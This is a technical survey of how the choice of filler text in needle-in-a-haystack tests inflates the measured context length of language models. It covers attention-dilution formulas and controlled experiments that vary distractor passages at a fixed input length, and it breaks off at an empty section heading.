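# How the choice of filler text inflates the measured context length of language models

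## How a padded test produces a context length

The context length of a language model is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Developers state this length, and researchers check it with tests. Many of these tests start from a short task, such as answering a question about one sentence, and surround the sentence with filler, or padding, which is text added only to make the input longer. The choice of filler can decide the result. A model may pass at 128,000 tokens when the filler consists of essays but fail at a small fraction of that length when the filler resembles the answer.

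A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer ones, or punctuation marks. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is about four characters or three-quarters of a word per token, but the exact count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Needle Threading* (2024), a study of how well models find facts in very long inputs, filled those inputs with pairs of random identifiers. GPT-4o's tokenizer split each pair into about 50 tokens and Gemini 1.5's into 75, so a million Gemini tokens came to only about 700,000 GPT-4o tokens. Two models with the same advertised context length can therefore hold different amounts of text.

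The context window is the tokens a model can draw on while it produces the next one. It often has to hold the model's output as well as the input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input (nearly 700,000 English words) and 128,000 output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a window of 1 million tokens.

A model's claimed length is the longest input its developer says it accepts. This figure doesn't show whether the model can find and use a sentence 600,000 tokens back. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes a model that accepts 128,000 tokens and can retrieve one fact at that length, but can handle a code change involving several related files only in much shorter inputs.

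### Building the test

The best-known test is the needle in a haystack. The tester first writes a sentence that contains the answer to a question, such as "The pass key for the north gate is 48213." This sentence is the evidence, or needle. The tester then gathers filler, the haystack, and trims it so that filler, evidence and question add up to the target length, say 64,000 tokens.

Testers insert the evidence at a chosen depth, expressed as a percentage. At 0% the evidence comes before all the filler, at 100% it comes after all of it, and at 25% it comes after about 16,000 tokens of it. The question, "What is the pass key for the north gate?", comes at the very end. The tester marks the model's answer right or wrong by searching it for the string 48213 or by having a second model compare it with the evidence.

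One answer at one length and depth proves little, so the tester repeats the test across a range of lengths and depths to produce a grid of scores. The simplest way to get a single score for each length is to average over the depths, but this can hide poor accuracy at particular depths. *Needle Threading* found that most models lost accuracy towards the middle of long inputs, so its single-needle figures use the score at the worst depth. Averaging would have given context lengths at least as long.

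The grid has no side for filler. The tester picks one kind of text at the start and uses it in every cell.

### Passkeys and essays

Later tests followed two designs from 2023. In *Landmark Attention*, Mohtashami and Jaggi extended the context of LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta with a 2,048-token window, and tested whether the extended model could retrieve text from far back in its input. They put a pass key, a random number between 1 and 50,000, at a random position in a long prompt. Before and after it they repeated the same few uninformative sentences, including "The grass is green. The sky is blue. The sun is yellow." At each length they tried 50 random keys and counted an answer as right if the first whole number in the output was the key. The unmodified model found the key up to slightly beyond 2,048 tokens and then failed completely, while the modified one still found it at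 32,000.

The filler suited that purpose. A model that cannot reach past 2,048 tokens will fail with any filler, so the simplest kind is enough to expose the fault. The problem arises when people treat the longest passing length as a measure of how much text a model can use.

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) soon used the same prompt to measure an "effective context window". The experimenters placed a five-digit key at 32 different distances from the end of the input and ran ten trials at each distance. They reported the greatest distance at which the model retrieved the key at least 20% of the time, provided it also did so at every shorter distance. A model is very unlikely to guess a five-digit number that often, so a 20% success rate is strong evidence that it can retrieve information from that distance, but a model can meet this standard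 while missing the key 80% of the time. By this standard, a version of LLaMA 7B reached a window of 32,768 tokens after only 200 steps of extra training.

When people refer to a needle-in-a-haystack test, most mean the one Greg Kamradt published in November 2023. His code, *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023), inserts a statement into a long document, asks a model to retrieve it, and repeats this at many lengths and depths. The document consisted of essays by the investor Paul Graham, joined end to end. The statement recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco; Haize Labs' *The Thorn in a HaizeStack Test for Long-Context Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reproduces its wording. One replication, the forum post *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, asked, "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?"

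Kamradt's charts in the slides *LLM Context Length Testing* show how well GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 found a fact placed at different depths in inputs of different lengths. The GPT-4 test used 15 depths and 15 lengths from 1K to 128K tokens (K stands for a thousand), or 225 cells, with a second run at the larger lengths. The Claude 2.1 test used 35 depths and 35 lengths up to 200K, or 1,225 cells, with the depths packed more closely near the top and bottom of the document. GPT-4 began to miss the fact at large lengths when it lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1 got steadily worse as the input grew. The captions describe the filler only as "a document".

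The test doesn't require essays, because the folder of background texts is a setting that anyone can change. But the two original fillers are still in use. *StateX* (2025), a paper on improving recall in recurrent networks, prints its test prompts side by side, one filled with the green grass text and the other with Paul Graham's essays.

Filler text is easy to produce at any length. The repeated passage from *Landmark Attention* is 19 words long, or about 25 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb, so one line of code can fill a 100,000-token input by repeating it about 4,000 times. Graham's essays yield over 120,000 tokens when joined, according to the forum post.

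Such filler is also very unlikely to contain the answer by accident, and checking a sentence about grass repeated 4,000 times doesn't require reading every copy. Filler closer in topic to the evidence takes more work to check. In *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber wrote evidence on the same themes as their filler. They first split the filler into chunks of one to three sentences, retrieved the ten closest to the question, and read them to check that none answered it.

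A better reason for using irrelevant filler is that it lets the input grow while the question and the evidence stay the same. In some other long-context tasks, the problem gets harder as the input grows, so nobody can tell whether a model failed because of the length or the difficulty. Hong and colleagues give the example of a search through a graph, where more tokens mean a bigger graph. Padding avoids this problem if the filler itself is neutral, but Hong and colleagues point out that testers usually just assume it is.

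### From green grass to a second pass key

Fillers differ in how closely they resemble the evidence. The table lists them from least to most similar. The evidence is again the pass key for the north gate, and the question is about that key. The examples are made up, except for the sentences about grass and sky.

| Kind of filler | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | "The grass is green. The sky is blue." |
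| Unrelated prose | An essay on how to start a company |
| Same-topic passage | A paragraph on who locks the gates at night, with no key in it |
| Same-format statement | The pass key for the south gate is 90577. |
| Conflicting statement | The pass key for the north gate is 31068. |

Repeated sentences and unrelated prose are neutral filler because they share neither subject nor format with the evidence. The other three are hard distractors, which resemble the evidence or the question but don't contain the answer.

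A model can find the evidence in neutral filler without reading closely, because the evidence is the only sentence with a number in it, or the only one about San Francisco. This shortcut fails when the filler has the same format as the evidence, because every line has a gate and a number, and the model has to match the one word that differs. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from NVIDIA, includes tasks of this sort. The evidence reads "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and another line gives 54321 for "large-model". In the hardest setting, such lines make up the entire haystack.

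Conflicting statements also make a test harder to score. If two lines give different keys for the north gate and nothing marks one as valid, the question has no single right answer, and an answer marked wrong is no evidence about the model. The tester has to supply a rule, such as that the later line replaces the earlier one. RULER has a task in which one lookup key has several values, but it avoids the conflict by asking for all of them.

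Real distractors do not always fit into one row. In one Chroma experiment, the evidence is a college classmate's best writing tip, which was to write every week. The researchers wrote four look-alikes: a tip from a professor, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high school classmate, and a classmate's tip that the speaker no longer believes in. The last comes close to a conflicting statement, and only the words "not anymore" rule it out.

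### From scores to an effective length

A column of scores still isn't a length. To get one, the tester picks a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a pass, and looks for the longest input that meets it. Write score(L) for the model's score at length L and τ for the threshold. Then

effective length = the largest tested L with score(L) ≥ τ.

Hsieh and colleagues use this rule to give each model an "effective" length, which they report beside its claimed length. Their threshold is an older model's score on short inputs.

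The following example uses invented numbers to show how filler affects the result. One model answers the same questions about the same evidence twice, once with the evidence placed among essays and once among statements in the same format as the evidence.

| Filler (invented scores) | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 89% |
| Same-format statements | 97% | 93% | 86% | 70% | 51% | 33% |

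At an 85% threshold, the effective length is 128K with essays as filler and 16K with same-format statements. The scores differ by only two points at 4K, so a tester who used only short inputs would conclude that the filler hardly mattered.

The same model's measured context length also changes with the threshold. At 95%, the model gets 64K with essays and 4K with same-format statements, a sixteenfold difference, up from eightfold at the previous threshold. At 50%, it gets 128K and 64K, a twofold difference. A developer who wanted a long figure could lower the threshold or choose an easier filler, and a reader who saw only the final number could not tell which the developer had done.

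The 128K in this example is only a lower bound. With essays as filler, the model never drops below 85%, and 128K is the longest context the tester tried. If the model accepts a million tokens, its score could cross the threshold at 150K, at 900K, or never. The tester can therefore report only "at least 128K", and the factor of eight becomes "at least eight". The 16K figure is also approximate. The model passes at 16K and fails at 32K, so its score crosses the threshold somewhere in between.

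Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asks for results in this form. In a test that required models to follow a chain of six variable assignments, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, got 30 of 30 trials right at 2K, 9 at 16K and 10 at 28K. At a threshold of 85%, its limit lies between 2K and 16K, and can't be placed more precisely because no scores are reported in between. The larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B got every trial right up to 28K, the longest input in the test, so their limits are at least 28K.

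Scores do not always fall smoothly as length increases, so a model may fail at 32K and pass at 64K. Taking the largest passing length gives 64K. The 2023 paper on positional interpolation used a stricter rule, under which every shorter distance has to pass too, and its figures could jump as a result. One model's effective window went from 32,768 tokens to 18,432 and back to 32,768 at successive checkpoints of the same training run. With ten trials per distance, bad luck at a single distance can cause such a drop.

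An effective length also depends on the task, even when the filler stays the same. *Needle Threading* used a threshold of 75% and measured length in characters because tokenizers differ. GPT-4o's effective length was 214,000 characters, its whole window, when it had to look up one value among thousands of similar entries, but only 14,000 when it had to find the ten entries that contained an asterisk. Verma treats effective context as a property of a task, a metric and a threshold together, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* ties it to a model, a configuration, a workload and a threshold. Neither lists filler separately from the task or the workload.

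A context length measured with one filler is inflated relative to a length measured with another if it is longer and the model, task and threshold are the same. In the invented example, the length measured with essays is at least eight times the length measured with same-format statements.

Whether 16K or 128K is the more useful figure depends on the task. Searching a novel for its only mention of a lighthouse is much like the test with essays as filler, so the 128K figure may be a good guide. For looking up one account in a ledger of thousands, the 16K figure is a better guide. If the ledger also contains outdated entries for the same account, even 16K may be too high.

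## Why unrelated text takes little attention from the answer

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that move information between tokens by a calculation called attention. When a model writes the first token of its answer, attention sets how much each earlier token contributes. These contributions add up to 1, so every filler token reduces the share left for the evidence. An unrelated token takes very little, while one that resembles the evidence can take hundreds of times more.

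### From raw scores to shares

A transformer does this calculation many times, in units called attention heads. In each head, the current token has a list of numbers called a query, and every token so far has a list called a key. To score a token, the head multiplies the query by that token's key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by a constant. The result is that token's raw attention score, or logit, which is high when its key matches the query.

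The softmax function then turns the raw scores into shares. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all tokens:

share of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens.

Each token also has a third list, its value, which carries its content. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by the shares, so a token with a share close to zero contributes almost nothing.

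Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 2 and 0. Their shares of attention are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%, because a token that scores 3 points higher gets about 20 times the share. If we add 100 tokens with a score of 0, the top token still gets 58%. If the 100 added tokens score 2 instead, the top token gets only 17%, even though the input is the same length.

The attention mass on the evidence is the total share of attention that its tokens receive. The logit margin of a piece of filler is the evidence's raw attention score minus the filler's, so filler with a large margin takes little attention from the evidence.

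### Mixing easy and hard filler

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) works out how the attention mass changes when hard distractors replace part of the filler at a fixed length. The easy filler was the old text about green grass and blue sky, and the hard distractors were Wikipedia passages related to the question but without the answer. These distractors therefore belong with the same-topic passages rather than the same-format or conflicting statements.

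Let the evidence have G tokens, each with raw score z, and let the filler have F tokens. A proportion p of the filler is hard, with margin Δₕ, and the rest is easy, with the larger margin Δₑ. The question and instructions add O tokens with margin Δₒ. The softmax total then has four parts:

- evidence: G · e^z
- easy filler: (1 − p) · F · e^(z − Δₑ)
- hard distractors: p · F · e^(z − Δₕ)
- question and instructions: O · e^(z − Δₒ)

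The attention mass is the first part divided by the sum of all four. Dividing top and bottom by G · e^z gives

attention mass = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c),

where a = (F/G) · e^(−Δₑ), b = (F/G) · e^(−Δₕ) and c = (O/G) · e^(−Δₒ). So a is the weight that the filler would have, relative to the evidence, if all of it were easy, and b is its weight if all of it were hard.

The denominator can also be written as 1 + a + c + p(b − a), which increases linearly with p because b is larger than a. The slope of its reciprocal is −(b − a) divided by the square of the denominator, so the curve is convex, falling steeply at first and leveling off as the denominator grows. The first hard distractors therefore lower the curve the most, because later ones add to a total that is already large.

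Gao and colleagues' own definitions of a, b and c leave out the division by G. Their proof counts the evidence as a single token, on the grounds that it is tiny compared with the filler. The ratio b/a, which most of their argument depends on, is the same either way, but the attention mass is not.

### Margins inside a model

The size of the effect depends on the two margins, which Gao and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They looked only at retrieval heads, the 1% to 2% of heads that find relevant text in the input. They picked these by ranking all heads on the raw scores from the question's tokens to the evidence in 50 examples, then measured the margins on 150 other examples.

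The margin was about 7 to 10 for easy filler and 2 to 3 for hard distractors. The gap between the two averaged 5.83, and e^5.83 is about 340, so one hard token had as much weight as about 340 easy ones. When 10% of the filler is hard, it has about 97% of the filler's total weight. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the gap averaged 6.52, so one hard token had as much weight as about 680 easy ones.

For example, if the evidence is 125 tokens, the filler is 128,000 tokens, and the margins are 8.3 and 2.5, which fall in these ranges, then a is about 0.25 and b is about 84. This calculation ignores the question and instructions.

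| Hard share of the filler | Hard tokens | Attention mass on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 1,280 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 12,800 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 64,000 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 128,000 | 0.01 |

When all the filler is easy, the evidence keeps four-fifths of the attention despite making up only a thousandth of the text. About 390 hard tokens, or three passages as long as the evidence, dilute attention as much as all 128,000 easy ones. Without the division by G, the formula would give an attention mass of 0.03 with easy filler alone, wrongly suggesting that even repeated sentences about grass take nearly all the attention from the evidence.

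The division also affects the shape of the curve. Gao and colleagues conclude that b/a alone determines the shape, which is true only if a is much larger than 1. When a is 0.25, the evidence keeps 60% of its starting attention after the first 1% of hard distractors, whereas their shortened formula gives 23%. The loss still comes early, but less abruptly than they suggest.

Suppose a tester called an input too long once the evidence had less than half of the attention. With the same numbers, the input would become too long at about 500,000 tokens with easy filler and about 1,500 with hard filler. The ratio between the two lengths is e^(Δₑ − Δₕ), or about 330, whatever threshold the tester sets. If accuracy followed attention exactly, the choice of filler could change a measured context length by a factor of hundreds.

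Accuracy falls less sharply than attention. Between all-easy and all-hard filler, the attention mass in the example falls by a factor of about 70, while Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of questions at 128,000 tokens fell only from 87% to 62%. A model may need only part of the attention it normally gives the evidence. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) found that one small model lost almost no accuracy until the attention mass dropped to about 0.35. The margins also come from only a few heads in two small models, while the answer depends on the whole network.

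The margins aren't constant either. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hard distractors' lead over easy filler shrank from 8.0 when 1% of the filler was hard to 4.1 when 90% was. Gao and colleagues take this as further support, because it means the first hard distractors have the largest lead. But how much attention the evidence loses to hard distractors depends on the margin between the two, not on the distractors' lead over easy filler. That margin stayed between about 2 and 3, so most of the change must have been in the easy filler, and the shrinking lead is weaker support than it appears.

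Finally, the formula treats every token in a passage as if it had the passage's average score. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so a passage with a few very high scores takes more attention than the formula predicts.

### What longer inputs do to attention

Even neutral filler takes a lot of attention from the answer if there is enough of it. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the highest and lowest raw scores in a head never differ by more than δ, no token's share of the attention can exceed e^δ/n in an input of n tokens. A transformer with a fixed vocabulary can produce only a limited range of scores, so in any head that attends to the whole input, every token's share shrinks towards zero as the input grows, whatever the filler.

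The theorem doesn't guarantee that this happens at lengths people use. When the researchers fed about 4,000 tokens of code to Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, δ averaged 5.69 across heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. At that length, a single token could get at most 7% of the attention in a head with the average δ. In the head with the largest δ, the limit would not drop below 100% until 2.6 million tokens, if δ stayed the same. So the theorem allows for a few sharp heads to stay focused on the evidence across a million tokens of neutral text.

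Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) express the problem as a margin, the gap between the evidence's score and the filler's, in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*. If m distractor tokens score within Δ of a one-token piece of evidence, the evidence's share of attention is at most 1/(1 + m · e^(−Δ)). To keep half of the attention when all the filler tokens have the same score, the evidence needs a margin equal to the natural logarithm of the number of filler tokens. That margin is 11.8 at 128,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million, so an input about eight times as long needs only 2 more points.

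Evidence that is 125 tokens long starts with an advantage of ln 125, or 4.8 points. Adding this to the 8.3-point margin for easy filler gives 13.1 points, which is enough for 128,000 tokens but not for a million. With hard distractors the margin is 2.5 points, so the total is only 7.3, which is too little for either length.

Bansal and colleagues also proved that reasoning at length before answering doesn't by itself solve the problem. The fraction of the evidence's signal that a reasoning token carries is at most the fraction of its attention that went to the evidence. Extra reasoning therefore helps only if the model first finds the evidence at some step.

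*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that gives exactly zero attention to any token that scores far enough below the best ones. The required gap doesn't grow with the length of the input, so neutral filler beyond the gap would take no attention at any length. A hard distractor that scored close to the evidence would still take some.

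These results treat scores as fixed or bounded, but real scores vary, and with more distractors, one is more likely to score very high. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) models the distractors' scores as independent draws from a normal distribution. The highest of N such scores is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average: about 3.0 for 100 distractors, 4.3 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million. The evidence's margin has to grow at least this fast to keep accuracy high. This is slower than the logarithm in Bansal and colleagues' result because it counts only the highest-scoring distractor and leaves out what the rest of the filler adds to the total.

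N is the number of effective distractors, meaning those with a real chance of scoring close to the evidence. A million tokens about grass might contain none, while a page of similar records might contain dozens. This makes the theory hard to test, because N can't be determined from the length of an input.

Ghaffari and colleagues tested whether attention scores follow a normal distribution in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, using 20, 50 and 100 distractor sentences. Neither model's scores fit one exactly, and at 100 sentences the scores weren't independent. In Llama, the highest score was within 7% of the prediction for all three counts. In Gemma, it was close to the prediction at 20 and 100 sentences, but at 50 it was 4.2 instead of the predicted 2.8. The theory gives the right order of magnitude at best.

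One of their experiments is weaker support than it looks. Gemma-3-4B had to find a secret code among 50 distractor sentences. It was right every time when none of them resembled the evidence, 67% of the time when one did, and 33% when two did. But the look-alikes gave conflicting codes and nothing marked one as valid, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess, scoring 50% with one look-alike and 33% with two. When the distractors had the same format but a different label, such as "backup code", accuracy stayed at 100% with as many as 100 of them.

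In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a 0.6-billion-parameter model that they trained to name the document in its input that best answers a query. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so later layers still received a strong signal, but it was a blend of wrong documents. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

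Length alone can't explain this, because the number of near misses grew with it. The full collection of 10,000 documents held 24 near misses for each query. Each smaller collection kept the right answers to all 400 queries and filled its remaining places at random from the full one, so at 500 documents an average query had fewer than one near miss.

### Trying to sharpen the softmax

If the softmax is the problem, an obvious fix is to sharpen it by dividing all raw scores by a number below 1, called the temperature. This widens every margin between scores. In the worked example with 10% hard distractors, a temperature of 0.9 would raise the attention mass on the evidence from 0.10 to 0.13.

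Gao and colleagues tried an attention temperature of 0.9 on Llama-3.1-8B without retraining it, and accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They argue that the model learned its weights at a temperature of 1, so changing the temperature disrupts the rest of the network even if the evidence gets more attention. That is plausible, though the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. Lowering the temperature also backfires whenever a distractor has the highest score, because that distractor then gains the most attention.

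Other attempts suggest that it matters whether the model is trained with the adjustment. Veličković and colleagues adjusted the temperature according to how spread out the attention was. In a toy model with a single head, trained to find the largest of up to 16 items, this raised accuracy on 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7% without retraining. In Gemma 2B, the same adjustment didn't work on problems from 30 algorithms until they fine-tuned the model with it. It then helped on nearly all 30. Gollapudi and colleagues trained their retriever with scores multiplied by the logarithm of the number of documents, which makes margins grow at the rate the theory requires. Accuracy at 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 17%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model of the same size.

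Gao and colleagues conclude that simple changes when the model is run can't remove the effect, but that is too broad a conclusion to draw from one uniform temperature. In *DySCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a path through a long list of links. As the input grew to 32,000 tokens, single-step accuracy fell from near-perfect to about 20%. At most steps the retrieval heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, but the attention mass on it had dropped sharply.

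Ye and colleagues used the retrieval heads to select tokens, then raised those tokens' attention scores in every head, without retraining the model. This improved Qwen3-8B's results on two long-context benchmarks at 128,000 tokens by up to 25% in relative terms. The method should work best against neutral filler, which the retrieval heads rank low. If they rank a hard distractor high along with the evidence, both scores rise by the same amount and the gap between them doesn't change.

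## Experiments that hold length fixed and change the filler

If one distracting token can take hundreds of times as much attention as a neutral one, accuracy should depend on what fills the input even when the length stays the same. To test this, researchers build two inputs with the same question, evidence and number of tokens, so length can't explain a difference in accuracy. They surround the evidence with neutral filler in one input and with hard distractors in the other.

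Ordinary long-context tests can't separate the effect of length from the effect of look-alike text. Adding search results to a prompt increases both, so either could cause a drop in the score. Liu fixed the length in a test built from short key-value statements. Liu credits Gao and colleagues with fixing length earlier, but considers Chroma's distractor test only partly controlled.

### Mixing hard passages into a fixed length

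Gao and colleagues took questions from four public datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA. Unlike the others, HotpotQA requires the model to combine several facts. The evidence for each question was a passage that contained the answer.

The experimenters used three kinds of filler:

- the repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky
- random passages from Wikipedia
- hard passages, which BM25, a keyword search method, had retrieved from Wikipedia for the question

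The experimenters used GPT-4o-mini to check every hard passage and discarded any that contained the answer, even in other words. They cut all filler into pieces of about 100 to 150 tokens and shuffled the pieces together with the evidence. Hard passages made up 0% to 100% of the filler, and the rest was either repeated sentences or random passages. They tested six lengths from 4K to 128K, with 200 examples per setting.

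GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers, because simple text matching had rejected 36 correct answers out of 200 on HotpotQA. When the experimenters checked 400 of its grades by hand, they found 17 correct answers that it had marked wrong.

These are the accuracies on Natural Questions at 128K:

| Model | All repeated sentences | 10% hard, rest repeated | All hard | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
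| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 91.5% |

Replacing all the repeated sentences with hard passages lowered the four models' scores by between 14 and 36 points. With 200 questions, chance can easily move a single score by 3 points, but the loss appeared in all 16 combinations of model and dataset at this length, ranging from 12.5 to 58 points. At 4K the loss was much smaller: 6.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions and 5 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

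Changing the filler can change a model's measured context length by a factor of 16 or more. At a threshold of 80%, Llama-3.1-8B's effective length on Natural Questions is at least 128K with repeated sentences and 8K with hard passages. Qwen3-Next-80B's is at least 128K with repeated sentences and 64K with hard passages, a factor of at least two.

Much of the loss came early. To measure this, Gao and colleagues defined a drop ratio:

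drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% hard − accuracy at 10% hard) / (accuracy at 0% hard − accuracy at 100% hard).

If every hard passage lowered accuracy by the same amount, the first tenth of them would cause 0.1 of the total loss. Gao and colleagues report a ratio of 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions at 128K, with repeated sentences as the other filler. Their accuracies give 0.63 for that model (22.5 points out of 35.5) and 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B, so they may have named the wrong model. With either figure, the first tenth of the hard passages caused more than half of the loss.

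This agrees with the convex curve that the attention formula predicts, but the ratio varies a lot. With repeated sentences at 128K, it ranges from 0.22 for Qwen3-Next-80B on PopQA to 1.02 for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. The ratio is also unreliable when the total loss is small. With random passages as the other filler, Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.5 points on HotpotQA at 10% hard but only 1 point at 100%, which gives a ratio of 5.5.

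Ten percent of a 128K input is about 100 passages, far more than Gao and colleagues suggest when they compare the early loss to a first drop of ink in water. At 1%, or about ten passages, Llama-3.2-1B had already lost 20.5 points on Natural Questions, while the three larger models had lost at most 3.5. With a 4K input, where 10% is only about three passages, Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing.

### Random passages are not free

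The last column of the table shows that Llama-3.2-1B scored 25 points lower and Qwen2.5-7B 23.5 points lower with random passages than with repeated sentences, even though the passages had nothing to do with the question. For these two models, the switch from repeated sentences to real prose accounted for most of the gap between the easiest and hardest filler.

On HotpotQA at 128K, changing the filler from repeated sentences to random passages lowered the scores of all four models by between 21 and 44 points. Changing from random to hard passages lowered them by at most another 8 points, and Qwen3-Next-80B scored 69% with both.

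A likely reason is that random Wikipedia passages share the evidence's format but not its subject, so the evidence is no longer the only encyclopedia text in the input. The model has to identify the evidence by subject instead, which is harder on HotpotQA because a question may not name everything the model needs to look up. So random passages from the same source as the evidence aren't fully neutral filler.

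### What happens when filler is removed

In practice, people who worry about distractors remove them, which also shortens the input. Gao and colleagues tried to separate these effects in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In an experiment called Filter Hard, they started with mostly hard passages and removed only those. In Filter Random, they started with mostly random passages and removed only those. The amounts of text, worked out from their percentages, were:

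| Total length | Filter Hard: hard / random | Filter Random: hard / random |
|---|---|---|
| 131K | 105K / 26K | 26K / 105K |
| 89K | 63K / 26K | 26K / 63K |
| 47K | 21K / 26K | 26K / 21K |
| 27K | 1K / 26K | 26K / 1K |

Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both experiments as the input shrank from 131K to 47K. Filter Hard achieved higher accuracy only between 47K and 27K, as the last hard passages were removed. Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly by shortening the input, and that removing hard passages in particular adds a benefit only when almost none are left.

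The matching gains are weaker evidence for this than they seem. At 128K, accuracy hardly changes between 20% and 80% hard filler when the rest is random. Averaged over the four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.5% at 20% hard and 63.4% at 80%, so the two inputs started with similar scores. At 47K they are almost the same mixture, so their scores should be close there too. The gains would therefore be about the same whatever the experimenters removed.

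The rise in Filter Random is more informative. Accuracy went up as the random passages were removed, even though the hard text stayed at about 26K tokens. If random passages behave like repeated sentences, the attention formula predicts almost no change. With 125 tokens of evidence and margins of 8.3 for neutral filler and 2.5 for hard filler, it predicts that removing all the random text raises the attention mass on the evidence by only about 1%, from a starting value of 0.055. For Filter Hard, it predicts an almost fivefold increase by 47K.

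Either random passages take more attention than repeated sentences, or extra length does harm in some other way. Gao and colleagues measured margins only for repeated sentences and hard passages, so the first explanation is still possible. If the margin for random passages were 5 instead of 8.3, removing them would raise the attention mass by about 30%.

Their accuracy tables also show the effect of adding other filler while the amount of hard text stays the same. An input of 128K tokens with 20% hard passages and one of 32K with 80% both contain about 26K tokens of hard text, but the longer input has about 96K more tokens of the other filler. Averaged over the four datasets, those extra tokens lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 6 points when they were repeated sentences and 9 when they were random passages. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by about 19 and 24 points. Random passages therefore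 did more harm, but repeated sentences also did some when hard passages were present. Qwen3-Next-80B was much less affected, losing at most 1.5 points on Natural Questions and PopQA and 5 to 7 on HotpotQA.

In a third experiment, Gao and colleagues shortened the input from 131K to 27K tokens while keeping hard text at 20%, 50% or 80% of the total. Accuracy rose along similar curves for all three shares. Shortening the input also reduced the amount of hard text, from about 26K to 5K tokens at the 20% share, although they describe the gain as the pure effect of length. The experiment still shows that the share of hard text alone predicts difficulty poorly once it is well above zero.

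*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) also removed filler while keeping the evidence, using BABILong, a test that hides simple facts about people and objects in the text of books. Cutting inputs of up to 32K tokens to a quarter of their length raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 19.6% to 27.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 32.5% to 42.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gained less than 2 points. Length isn't fixed here, so the gains could come from removing the prose or from having fewer tokens. But the result fits the pattern in Gao and colleagues' tables, where unrelated prose lowers weaker models' scores a good deal and stronger models' scores only a little.

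### Whole documents as distractors

These mixtures contain many short passages. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) used a few whole documents instead and tested newer models. It took 270 questions that people had written about 85 long PDFs, such as reports and papers, and converted the PDFs to text. Each model received the document a question was about, alone or with two or four others.

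The hard documents covered the same topic as the source but didn't contain the answer. Luo and colleagues found them by searching, screened them with Claude models and checked them by hand. They used hard documents from other questions as the random documents for each question, so both sets held the same kinds of document, each 10 to 40 pages long.

| Model | Source alone | 2 random | 2 hard | 4 random | 4 hard |
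|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

gpt-5-mini scored 3.0 points lower with two hard documents than with two random ones (8 questions), and 4.1 points lower with four (11 questions). Pooled over both sizes, the gap is statistically significant (p = 0.016). The other models show no consistent gap. gemini-3.5-flash did slightly better with four hard documents than with four random ones, and grok-4.3 did slightly better with two. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

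The lengths don't match exactly. With two documents, the median input had 11% more characters when the documents were hard than when they were random, and with four it had 6% more. This could exaggerate the effect of topic, but probably not by much, since adding two random documents more than doubled the length of the input without lowering gpt-5-mini's performance.

The design may also understate the effect, because some random documents may be related to the source. Many questions also ask for a detail specific to one document, so another report on the same topic may contain nothing that could be mistaken for the answer.

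### Short snippets from a search engine

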